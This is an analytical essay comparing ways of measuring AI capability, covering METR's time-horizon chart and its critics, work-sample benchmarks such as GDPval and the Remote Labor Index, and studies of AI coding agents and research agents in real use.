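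Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes much longer tasks, which let METR measure models that had passed the old limit. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so Astra's "working week" probably depends more on judgement than GPT-5's three hours did.

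METR has also tried a measure based on money, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and two older ones made no real progress. The measure doesn't require human completion times, but METR considers its estimate of the human costs very uncertain.

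### Whose working time it is

METR's human completion times come mostly from contractors who had never seen the material. To check how much this matters, METR gave real problems from one of its own software projects to both the project's maintainers and contractors. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

Three AI models tried the same problems, and their results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Measured in contractor time, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project. The evidence is thin, because it consists of four comparisons, and in one of them the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

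The easiest problem for the maintainers was writing simple comments in ten files, which took them less than five minutes. A contractor needed over an hour and a half, and the models failed in about 30 attempts. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the project. A company that timed its own staff on its tasks and compared those times with METR's horizon would badly overestimate what a model could do there.

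Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains instead that METR took its human data from a very small and biased sample of its peers. The sample is certainly unusual, since most of the testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR also paid them bonuses for finishing faster than others. METR accepted in its January note that top engineers would be faster still. A less select group would presumably have been slower, which would have made the tasks count as longer and the models look better.

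Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human testers, using the same method as for the models. It was only about 90 minutes, although METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. By this measure, OpenAI's o3 had already overtaken them in April 2025, with a time horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up so that they could move on to a task they were better at.

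That is a reasonable explanation, but it means the chart has no fair human line to compare the models with. METR counts all of a model's failures but discards people's failures. It measures a task's length by how long the people who succeeded took, and on the longer tasks, often fewer than half succeeded. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, so it probably understates the models' abilities.

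### Other kinds of work

The horizon applies to the kind of task METR tested. METR later used the method in other fields and found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where a model looks at a screen and clicks on things. This was partly because of poor perception. If the same ratio held for a model with a 12-hour horizon on software, its horizon for screen work would be 7 to 18 minutes. The January note also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

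METR found exponential growth in these other fields too. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a single figure for "AI's time horizon" is meaningless unless it refers to a specific field.

In at least one case, human time doesn't seem to predict difficulty. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance software jobs with real prices, which should be a fair guide to how many hours an engineer needs. OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. METR's note says its author still doesn't know why. If length doesn't predict success on a set of tasks, METR's curve is flat and the horizon can't be calculated.

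### Tidy and messy tasks

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. A program must be able to mark the answer, so the goal is always clear. Nothing else in the environment changes while the model is thinking. The model doesn't have to deal with colleagues or competitors, few tasks limit the resources it can use, and very few penalize a single mistake.

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 such features of real work, which they called "messiness" factors, and counted how many applied to each of their longer tasks. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Records of individual attempts suggest two reasons. Models had trouble when they couldn't check their own answers, as in a task where they had to guess a hidden function while testing their guesses sparingly. They also tended not to look for information they lacked. When told that a file explained how to use a piece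 of software, they usually guessed first and read the file only after getting an error.

Witkin points out that no model in METR's paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which he considers the more realistic half. He argues that this should have been the main result, and that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

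His first point rightly corrects anyone who reads the chart as a measure of ordinary office work. But the 30% figure comes from models released up to early 2025, when the best horizon was under two hours, and some of those messy tasks were much longer than that. In his second point, he leaves out the other half of METR's result. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

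That finding is weak evidence about work where people disagree on what a good result is, because a program could mark even the tasks in the messier half. METR has since found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

Most of these objections concern the level of the horizon, meaning the length of task a given model can do today. They matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to give a model a job this month, but much less to a forecast, as long as the error stays the same from one model to the next.

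Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a month of work, or 167 hours, would take eight more doublings, or about 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, the extra doubling would delay this by 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

The same arithmetic applies to the larger gaps. The table shows how much later models would reach a given horizon if METR's figures were too high by a constant factor:

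| METR's figure is too high by | Delay if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Delay if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 16 months | 9 months |
| 18 times | 29 months | 17 months |
| 100 times | 47 months | 27 months |

At the recent pace, even a hundredfold error in the chart would postpone any given milestone by a little over two years. That is a long time for many decisions, but not for the question of whether AI might transform the economy within a couple of decades.

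Errors that vary with the length of the task are more serious, because they change the slope. Kwa and colleagues found one when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using annotators' estimates of how long each problem takes. The horizon seemed to double about every 70 days, roughly twice as fast as on METR's own tasks over a similar period. The annotators had probably underestimated the times for the easiest problems the most, which made the weaker, older models look worse than they were and so exaggerated the improvement.

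METR's main chart could have a similar flaw among its longest tasks. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of them have no measured human times. If METR's guesses for those tasks are consistently too high, the acceleration in 2025 was smaller than it looked, and the reverse is true if they are too low. Such errors would hardly affect the trend over the whole series, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000.

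Training may also distort the slope. Developers can train models on any task that software can mark, and they train heavily on tasks of this kind. Models could therefore improve faster on METR's tests than on work that software can't mark. METR acknowledges this problem in its note and says that to avoid it, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do.

Even if the measured trend is correct, it may change. In *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the blog *Second Thoughts* objected in 2025 that people had taken METR's paper as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. It argued that the paper said little about AGI beyond providing evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The paper still says little about AGI, since a month-long horizon on software tasks isn't the ability to replace most workers. But the evidence against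 aggressive forecasts depended on a doubling time of seven months, and it is weaker now that the horizon is doubling in about half that time.

AI might speed up the trend by helping to develop its successors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The estimate may also overstate the real improvement because it comes from tasks that are easy to check.

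### Whether the gap with real work is growing

The argument that a constant error only delays a forecast fails if the error isn't constant. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, claims the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He uses figures OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on how often AI agents complete the companies' internal research tasks. He puts the 80% horizon on this work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for tasks that may have been impossible or unclear. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

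Those estimates come from a rule of thumb that converts a model's score on a general capabilities index into a time horizon, not from METR's own measurements. Part of the gap also arises because people inside the company work faster than METR's contractors. If they work ten times faster, the most Naam allows, the remaining gap is only about three- or fourfold.

His claim about the trend matters more. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the success rates for two bands of task length:

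| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough calculation treats each band as a single length near its middle and draws METR's curve through the two points. This gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. On the same two curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16.

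So Naam's conclusion depends on the success rate he chose. OpenAI's agents got much better at completing long tasks some of the time, but they didn't become much more reliable on short ones. The task lengths for 80% success are especially uncertain because they are far shorter than any task in the table. Researchers may also have given the agents harder or vaguer work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

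The 50% figure is probably the better guide for a research team that can easily check an agent's work and try again. When checking takes nearly as long as doing the job, the 80% figure is more relevant, and Naam has a reasonable case on that measure.

OpenAI's figures also vary widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that required writing code to run finished models.

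METR's November update includes some tasks that depend on judgement and have no correct answer for a program to check. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports, citing MIT Technology Review. These are poor results for systems that can finish a week of software work, but METR has only one round of data, so nobody can yet tell how quickly models are improving at such tasks.

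## Tests made from paid professional work

Work-sample tests give models assignments like those that people do for pay. They are meant to show whether AI can do a particular assignment, which is usually what an employer wants to know, while a time horizon describes the length of tasks AI can finish.

Scores on these tests vary widely, even for models of the same period. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the best scores on three of the tests in February 2026. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model matched or beat a professional on 74% of tasks. The best score was 30% on APEX-Agents, which Mercor built from banking, consulting and legal work, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects. Claude Opus 4.6 set both of the lower scores, so a difference in models can't explain the gap between those two.

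### Five tests compared

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations that people mostly do on computers, from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the model's output with a professional's, without being told which is which.

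Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) by buying finished projects from freelancers, along with the original briefs and files. The 240 projects include product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements, and clients had paid an average of $633 each for them. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's.

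*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, taken from projects that experts had already completed. The agent works on a virtual computer with professional software installed, and a program checks most of the results. In a typical task, the agent must move a running cheetah from one video into another by tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours.

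*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started from a survey that asked more than 1,500 workers which of their duties they would like AI to take over. Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts. Its 130 tasks come with files that may contradict each other, and an AI judge marks the results against about 36 yes-or-no criteria per task.

GDPx, the newest of the five, comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. Under30CEO, a business website, reports that GDPx gives models long assignments in eleven fields inside simulated workplaces. In the finance test, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files.

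| Test | What the model gets | Human time | Judge | Recent best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Full instructions and the files it needs | About 7 hours | Experts | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | The client's brief and the files it needs | 29 hours on average | Trained evaluators | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Instructions, files and professional software | Hours to weeks | Mostly programs | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
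| JobBench | Instructions and files that may conflict | – | An AI model | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) |
| GDPx | A simulated workplace with many files | – | – | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) |

Scores differ between tests even within a single field. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged roughly 50 to 55% on business and legal work, counting partial credit. GPT-5.5 scored 47.7% on JobBench's business and finance tasks. On GDPx, nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

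Any two of these tests differ in more than one way, so comparing their scores can't show which difference matters most. Comparing results within a single test is more informative.

### Finding the context

A GDPval prompt includes everything the model needs to know, but a large part of an office job is often working out what the boss wants and where the figures are.

To see how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. The underlying tasks were the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that the fuller instructions helped. But the professionals had presumably worked from the full instructions, and a person given only the short prompt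 might have done worse too.

JobBench tasks require the model to find more for itself than GDPval tasks do. One GDPval task for technical sales staff is to revise a quote using a list of prices and freight costs. The equivalent JobBench task is to put together a whole bid from a site survey, a product catalogue, internal prices and a competitor's quote. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval and 38.9% on JobBench.

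Part of that 44-point gap comes from scoring rather than context, because one score is a success rate against professionals and the other is a share of available points. A better comparison is between JobBench's main tasks and its easy ones, which cover the same occupations but need no web search and have fewer conflicts between files. Models score 26 to 31 points higher on the easy tasks, but these also require less reasoning and fewer finished documents, so even this difference overstates the effect of context.

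GDPx takes this much further, with 2,000 files. Under30CEO compares the model's job to a junior associate's, but a junior associate could ask a colleague which folders to ignore. A model that scores zero on GDPx might still be able to analyse the deal if someone gave it the right 20 files. But the zero suggests that a firm would have to pay someone to pick out those files, and GDPval's scores don't reflect that cost.

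### Comparison with a person, or acceptance by a client

GDPval counts a task as a success if an expert prefers the model's output to a professional's or calls it a tie, so a model can match the professionals while scoring well below 100%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. With the same share of ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would have scored 57%. By the graders' judgement, the best models now do these tasks better than the professionals did, but GPT-5.4's score of 83% doesn't mean that 83% of its work was fit to use.

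GDPval's data suggest that acceptance by a client is not a stricter standard than beating a professional in a direct comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's. The experts rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, around half acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, and 23% better than it.

GPT-5's success rate on GDPval was about 39%, counting work as successful if it was at least as good as a professional's. If the reviewed outputs were typical and its successful ones were all usable, GPT-5 would have scored about 82% on a test of whether its work was good enough to use.

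GPT-5 scored only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, where the work had to be both acceptable to a client and as good as the freelancer's. But the wording of the evaluators' question can't explain most of a gap that large.

GDPval's experts took 109 minutes on average to judge an output for the first time, compared with about 11 minutes for the Index's evaluators. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the Index's evaluators. The higher rate doesn't show that the Index's grading was more reliable, because two evaluators who each rejected 97% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work gets more complex.

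The Index also has no human baseline. The original freelancers may have been able to ask the client questions and revise their work, while the AI gets only the brief. A second freelancer given only the same brief might not score 100% either.

### Credit for unfinished work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long computer workflows that require carrying information between applications until the final piece of work is complete. Claude Opus 4.8 has a published score of 20.6% and GPT-6 Astra has one of 72.6%. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the one for Opus 4.8 counts only workflows it finished completely, while Astra's includes partial credit.

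Sun and colleagues report both measures for the same runs. These are the results for GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness:

| Part of Agents' Last Exam | Tasks with full marks | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Middle | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Hardest | 0.0% | 11.2% |

On the easiest tasks, giving partial credit raises the score by 27 points for the same output. The choice of scoring method can also reverse a ranking. With a harness that Sun and colleagues built, GPT-5.5 got full marks on fewer of the easiest tasks (32.8%) but had a higher average score (67.4%).

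The same problem affects Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Across all three parts, GPT-5.5 scored 24% when only full marks counted and roughly 42% with partial credit. Astra's result is therefore a much bigger improvement if OpenAI counted only full marks than if it gave partial credit.

Partial credit can also be strict. JobBench groups its criteria into chains and gives points for a chain only if the work meets every criterion in it. Suppose a task has 36 criteria in six equal chains, and an agent misses three of them. It has met 92% of the criteria, but it scores 50% if the misses fall in three different chains and 83% if they all fall in one. Under AutomationBench's all-or-nothing rule, it would score zero in both cases.

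Full completion is the better measure when nobody will check or repair the work, as with an agent that updates customer records overnight. Partial credit suits a draft that someone will finish, although fixing the last 10% can take longer than redoing the whole job.

A strict pass mark also makes progress look more abrupt than it is. When every model scored below 3% on the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare the AI systems' work directly, and newer models generally did better, even though little of their work passed. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, likewise found mostly broad, gradual progress in over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. They used only text-based tasks that language models could plausibly do, so their finding may not apply to animation or floor plans.

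### The kind of work and the equipment

The subject matter of a test probably has a large effect too. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of work with images, video, audio and 3D models, partly because its evaluators had to be able to inspect the work in a web browser. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing. Brand and Burnham note that AI systems are generally weaker at work that goes beyond text.

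Task length only partly explains how well models score. APEX-Agents tasks take experts about two hours, much less than GDPval's, but the best score on them was less than half the best score on GDPval. Models do best on GDPval's shortest tasks, as METR's approach would predict. But on the Index, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success didn't fall as human time increased. Current models can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but in minutes they can finish some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours. The Index's results therefore can't give a meaningful time horizon, and neither can those from SWE-Lancer's software jobs.

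Scores also depend on the time and tools models are given. In the Index's first runs, models had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. The latest runs allowed up to 24 hours and provided more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better conditions. Better models probably account for much of it, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the developers had extended the time limit and added software.

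The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, based on the 218 projects evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model. The Center's 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so it probably includes the 22 projects missing from The Decoder's figure.

The way test makers choose tasks can raise or lower scores. Mercor's experts used language models to make APEX-Agents tasks harder. Li and colleagues kept a JobBench task only if various AI agents had between them passed more than 90% of its marking scheme. This removes impossible tasks, but also tasks that every current agent fails, which are the ones most likely to reveal a weakness that all models share.

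### Why the work failed

The failures in these studies fall roughly into three groups: missing skill, missing context and unreliable checking. The studies use their own categories, and some failures could fit more than one group.

AI's lack of skill is clearest in visual work. Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of AI outputs were poor quality, including childlike drawings made of simple shapes and houses that looked different from one view to the next. Fable 5 produced a much better ring design than earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety still considered the prongs unprofessional.

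Agents can also lack professional knowledge. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote improvised scripts where a professional would have used specialist software. Sun and colleagues blame a lack of knowledge about the field, which is plausible, but training largely on programming could produce the same habit.

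GPT-5's drop in performance on the shortened GDPval prompts is the best example of a failure caused by missing context. Gemini and Grok models often ignored data in files they had received, which looks similar but isn't a lack of context.

Some of the strangest results occurred because AI systems don't reliably check their work. On the Remote Labor Index, one video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and 17.6% of outputs had corrupted files. A person who opened the file before sending it would have noticed either problem.

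These failures may be the easiest to reduce. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to turn each document into images and look at them before submitting. It then inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and its success rate against professionals rose by five percentage points. Serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell only from 86% to 64%, so the model often looked at a bad slide and either missed the problem or couldn't fix it.

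AI judges have the same trouble. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Index and adjusted it until it matched human judgements of earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

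This raises some doubt about JobBench, which relies on an AI judge. Li and colleagues checked the judge against a stronger AI model, and the two models' scores differed by no more than 0.7 points, but both could make the same mistakes. That risk is smaller than on the Index because JobBench's criteria mostly concern specific facts and numbers.

### What checking does to the savings

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time that AI would save if an expert asked a model to do a task, checked the result, and did the task from scratch if it wasn't good enough:

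expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − success rate) × human time

On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to check a result. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which makes it about 90 times as fast as the expert if nobody checks its work. If the expert checks every result and redoes the 61% of tasks that GPT-5 fails, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working without GPT-5.

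If the other numbers stayed the same, GPT-5.4's success rate of 83% would cut the expected time to about 182 minutes, making the expert 2.2 times as fast. A model that always succeeded would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because checking would still take 109 minutes. As models improve, the time saved depends more on how quickly people can check the work, or on whether they are willing to stop checking it.

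The calculation is rough. It leaves out the time needed to write a full brief, which makes AI look better. It also assumes that nobody would have checked the human's work and that the expert starts from scratch after a failure, though many of the failed outputs were good enough to repair.

### Who makes the tests

OpenAI sells some of the models that GDPval tests, so it benefits when they score well. The paper that launched GDPval nevertheless ranked a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, first with 47.6%. Graders may also have recognised some of the models, since OpenAI's often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

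Low scores can also be good for a test maker's business. Like Mercor, Scale AI sells AI developers data to fix the weaknesses its tests expose. SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI industry, and 14 specialist partners supplied the tasks for GDPx. Zapier, which made AutomationBench, would benefit if more companies ran agents across the applications it connects. Universities led Agents' Last Exam and JobBench, though some of JobBench's authors also list an affiliation with Bake AI.

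This is a reason to look at how much outsiders can check, though it doesn't show that any of the scores are wrong. GDPval has published 220 of its 1,320 tasks and Agents' Last Exam about 150 of 1,490. The Remote Labor Index keeps nearly all its projects private, which guards against leaks but limits outside scrutiny.

### What work samples add and leave out

*READY or Not* (2026) points out that exams such as Humanity's Last Exam score isolated answers and don't measure whether an agent can carry out a task or whether people can rely on it. A work sample requires a finished product, so the model has to choose which facts matter, use the right software and deliver a file that opens. GPT-5.5 with Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work, but got full marks on only 23.3% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam that an agent could attempt from the command line.

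These tests leave out most dealings with other people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that involved communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge or proprietary software. An agent could get a perfect score on both tests and still be unable to calm an angry customer or notice that two departments have misunderstood each other.

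Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would mean people spend more time delegating and checking work, much as programmers already do with coding agents, but not that AI can take over whole jobs. That is a sensible reading, though the tests provide almost no evidence either way about the parts of a job they exclude.

Work samples also leave out responsibility for mistakes, which on the job may harm a patient or lose a client. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval catastrophic, or roughly 1 in 55 of all its outputs. A professional's work on one of these tasks costs $361 on average. If a catastrophic error costs about $20,000, a company that used GPT-5's work unchecked would lose as much from these errors as it saved on wages. Professionals make serious mistakes too, but GDPval doesn't report how often.

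Finally, in a typical work sample, the agent starts every task as if it were new to the job. Employees learn over months which customers pay late and how the manager likes reports, and they improve by learning from early mistakes. Some newer tests try to measure part of this. *π-Bench* (2026) gives assistants a series of connected sessions in roles such as pharmacist and law trainee. Each session starts with a vague request, and a preference that the user reveals in one session may matter in a later one. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses connected professional assignments, so that experience from one can help with the next. Researchers can use tests like these to compare an agent's later assignments with its first, which they can't do with a set of unrelated tasks, even realistic ones.

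## Studies that compare test scores with results in use

A work-sample test ends when someone marks the result, but on the job the result still has to be useful. Suppose a software company buys a coding agent that scores 80% on a benchmark, but a year later the company has released only 10% more software. The test may have overstated the agent's ability, so engineers have to rewrite much of its code. The code may be good but wait weeks for someone to have time to review it. Or half the engineers may not be using the agent.

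Forecasters need to know which of these happened, because better models would fix bad code but wouldn't make a reluctant engineer try them, and they could make a review queue longer. Most of the evidence comes from software, because software projects keep detailed records of every change.

### The same code, judged more strictly

The most direct check is to grade the same AI output twice, once with automatic tests and once by the standards of the people who would use it. METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* describes an early example from August 2025, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, between 20 minutes and four hours.

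The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its solutions and found that none was good enough to add to the project as written. All four that had passed the maintainers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and three had formatting problems.

METR estimated that fixing each of these four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that maintainers had needed for a typical task. These are rough guesses, and METR's staff had the maintainers' solutions to compare with, which makes faults easier to find. Both projects also have stricter standards than much other software.

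METR (2026) published a larger study in March, in which four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one. Five models from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote the pull requests, and the most recent was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted 68% of them. METR scored the models relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

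Without the human comparison, the gap would have been 35 points, so nearly a third of the apparent shortfall came from maintainers judging AI's work as strictly as people's.

Automatic tests can also reject correct code, as OpenAI has found with tests taken from pull requests. To look for such cases, METR showed the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests. It found valid solutions for only one of 27 problems, so on these projects the tests were too lenient far more often than too strict.

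It's less clear whether the gap is growing. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. Newer models also failed for less serious reasons. Maintainers accepted hardly more of Claude Opus 4's changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of the rejected changes worked and were turned down only because they were badly written.

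METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't meet the maintainers' standards. Each model had one attempt, whereas a person can usually fix the problems maintainers point out and try again.

### Timing developers with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure how AI affects the total time a job takes, including time spent writing instructions and checking results. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025, when the leading coding tools used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

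This surprised METR, because the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The maintainers' high standards probably explain part of the difference. The developers also knew their projects well, so AI could save them less time.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones, and together they submitted more than 800 tasks:

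| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the second set of results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but 2 with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led to more refusals.

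Holding back a few tasks can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to about 18, a saving of about two-thirds. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

However, a developer without AI might never have started a 20-hour task, in which case AI didn't save 18 hours. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey published in May, but warned that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

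Nobody knows how much the missing tasks matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions that deliberately favoured large effects. Its author doesn't offer this as a best guess. METR thinks the speed-up could be much higher for the developers and tasks that its trial missed.

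The refusals are also evidence that developers found AI useful, since they were turning down paid work on tasks they had chosen. But they don't prove that AI made anyone faster, because the first trial showed that developers' estimates of their speed can be unreliable, and some people may just find the work more pleasant with AI.

### A whole research project

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the much larger job of investigating the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed too much for a model to handle reliably. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to powerful computers to write its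 own paper. The original authors then marked the agents' papers.

They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small experiments with artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults before the agents finished. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol later attempted one of the projects in a different harness and had similar problems, though it used up its budget in just over two days.

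The engineering went much better. The agents fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with very little human help. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators who worked on AI research, evaluation and policy for predictions. Of the 11 who answered the relevant question, 9 wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

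Two papers are too few to support a general conclusion. The judges knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The original authors had worked for months, and nobody gave another human researcher the same six days. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

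Some AI-written papers have done better in blind peer review. The company Intology reported that a major language-research conference had accepted one in 2025. But a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them.

### A company that set out to double its output

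In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into a project) per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The developers mainly used Cursor and later Claude Code, and the newest model released during the study was Claude Opus 4.6.

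Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But other things were changing at the company too, so the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. By this measure, AI had raised output to 1.46 times its previous level by April 2026.

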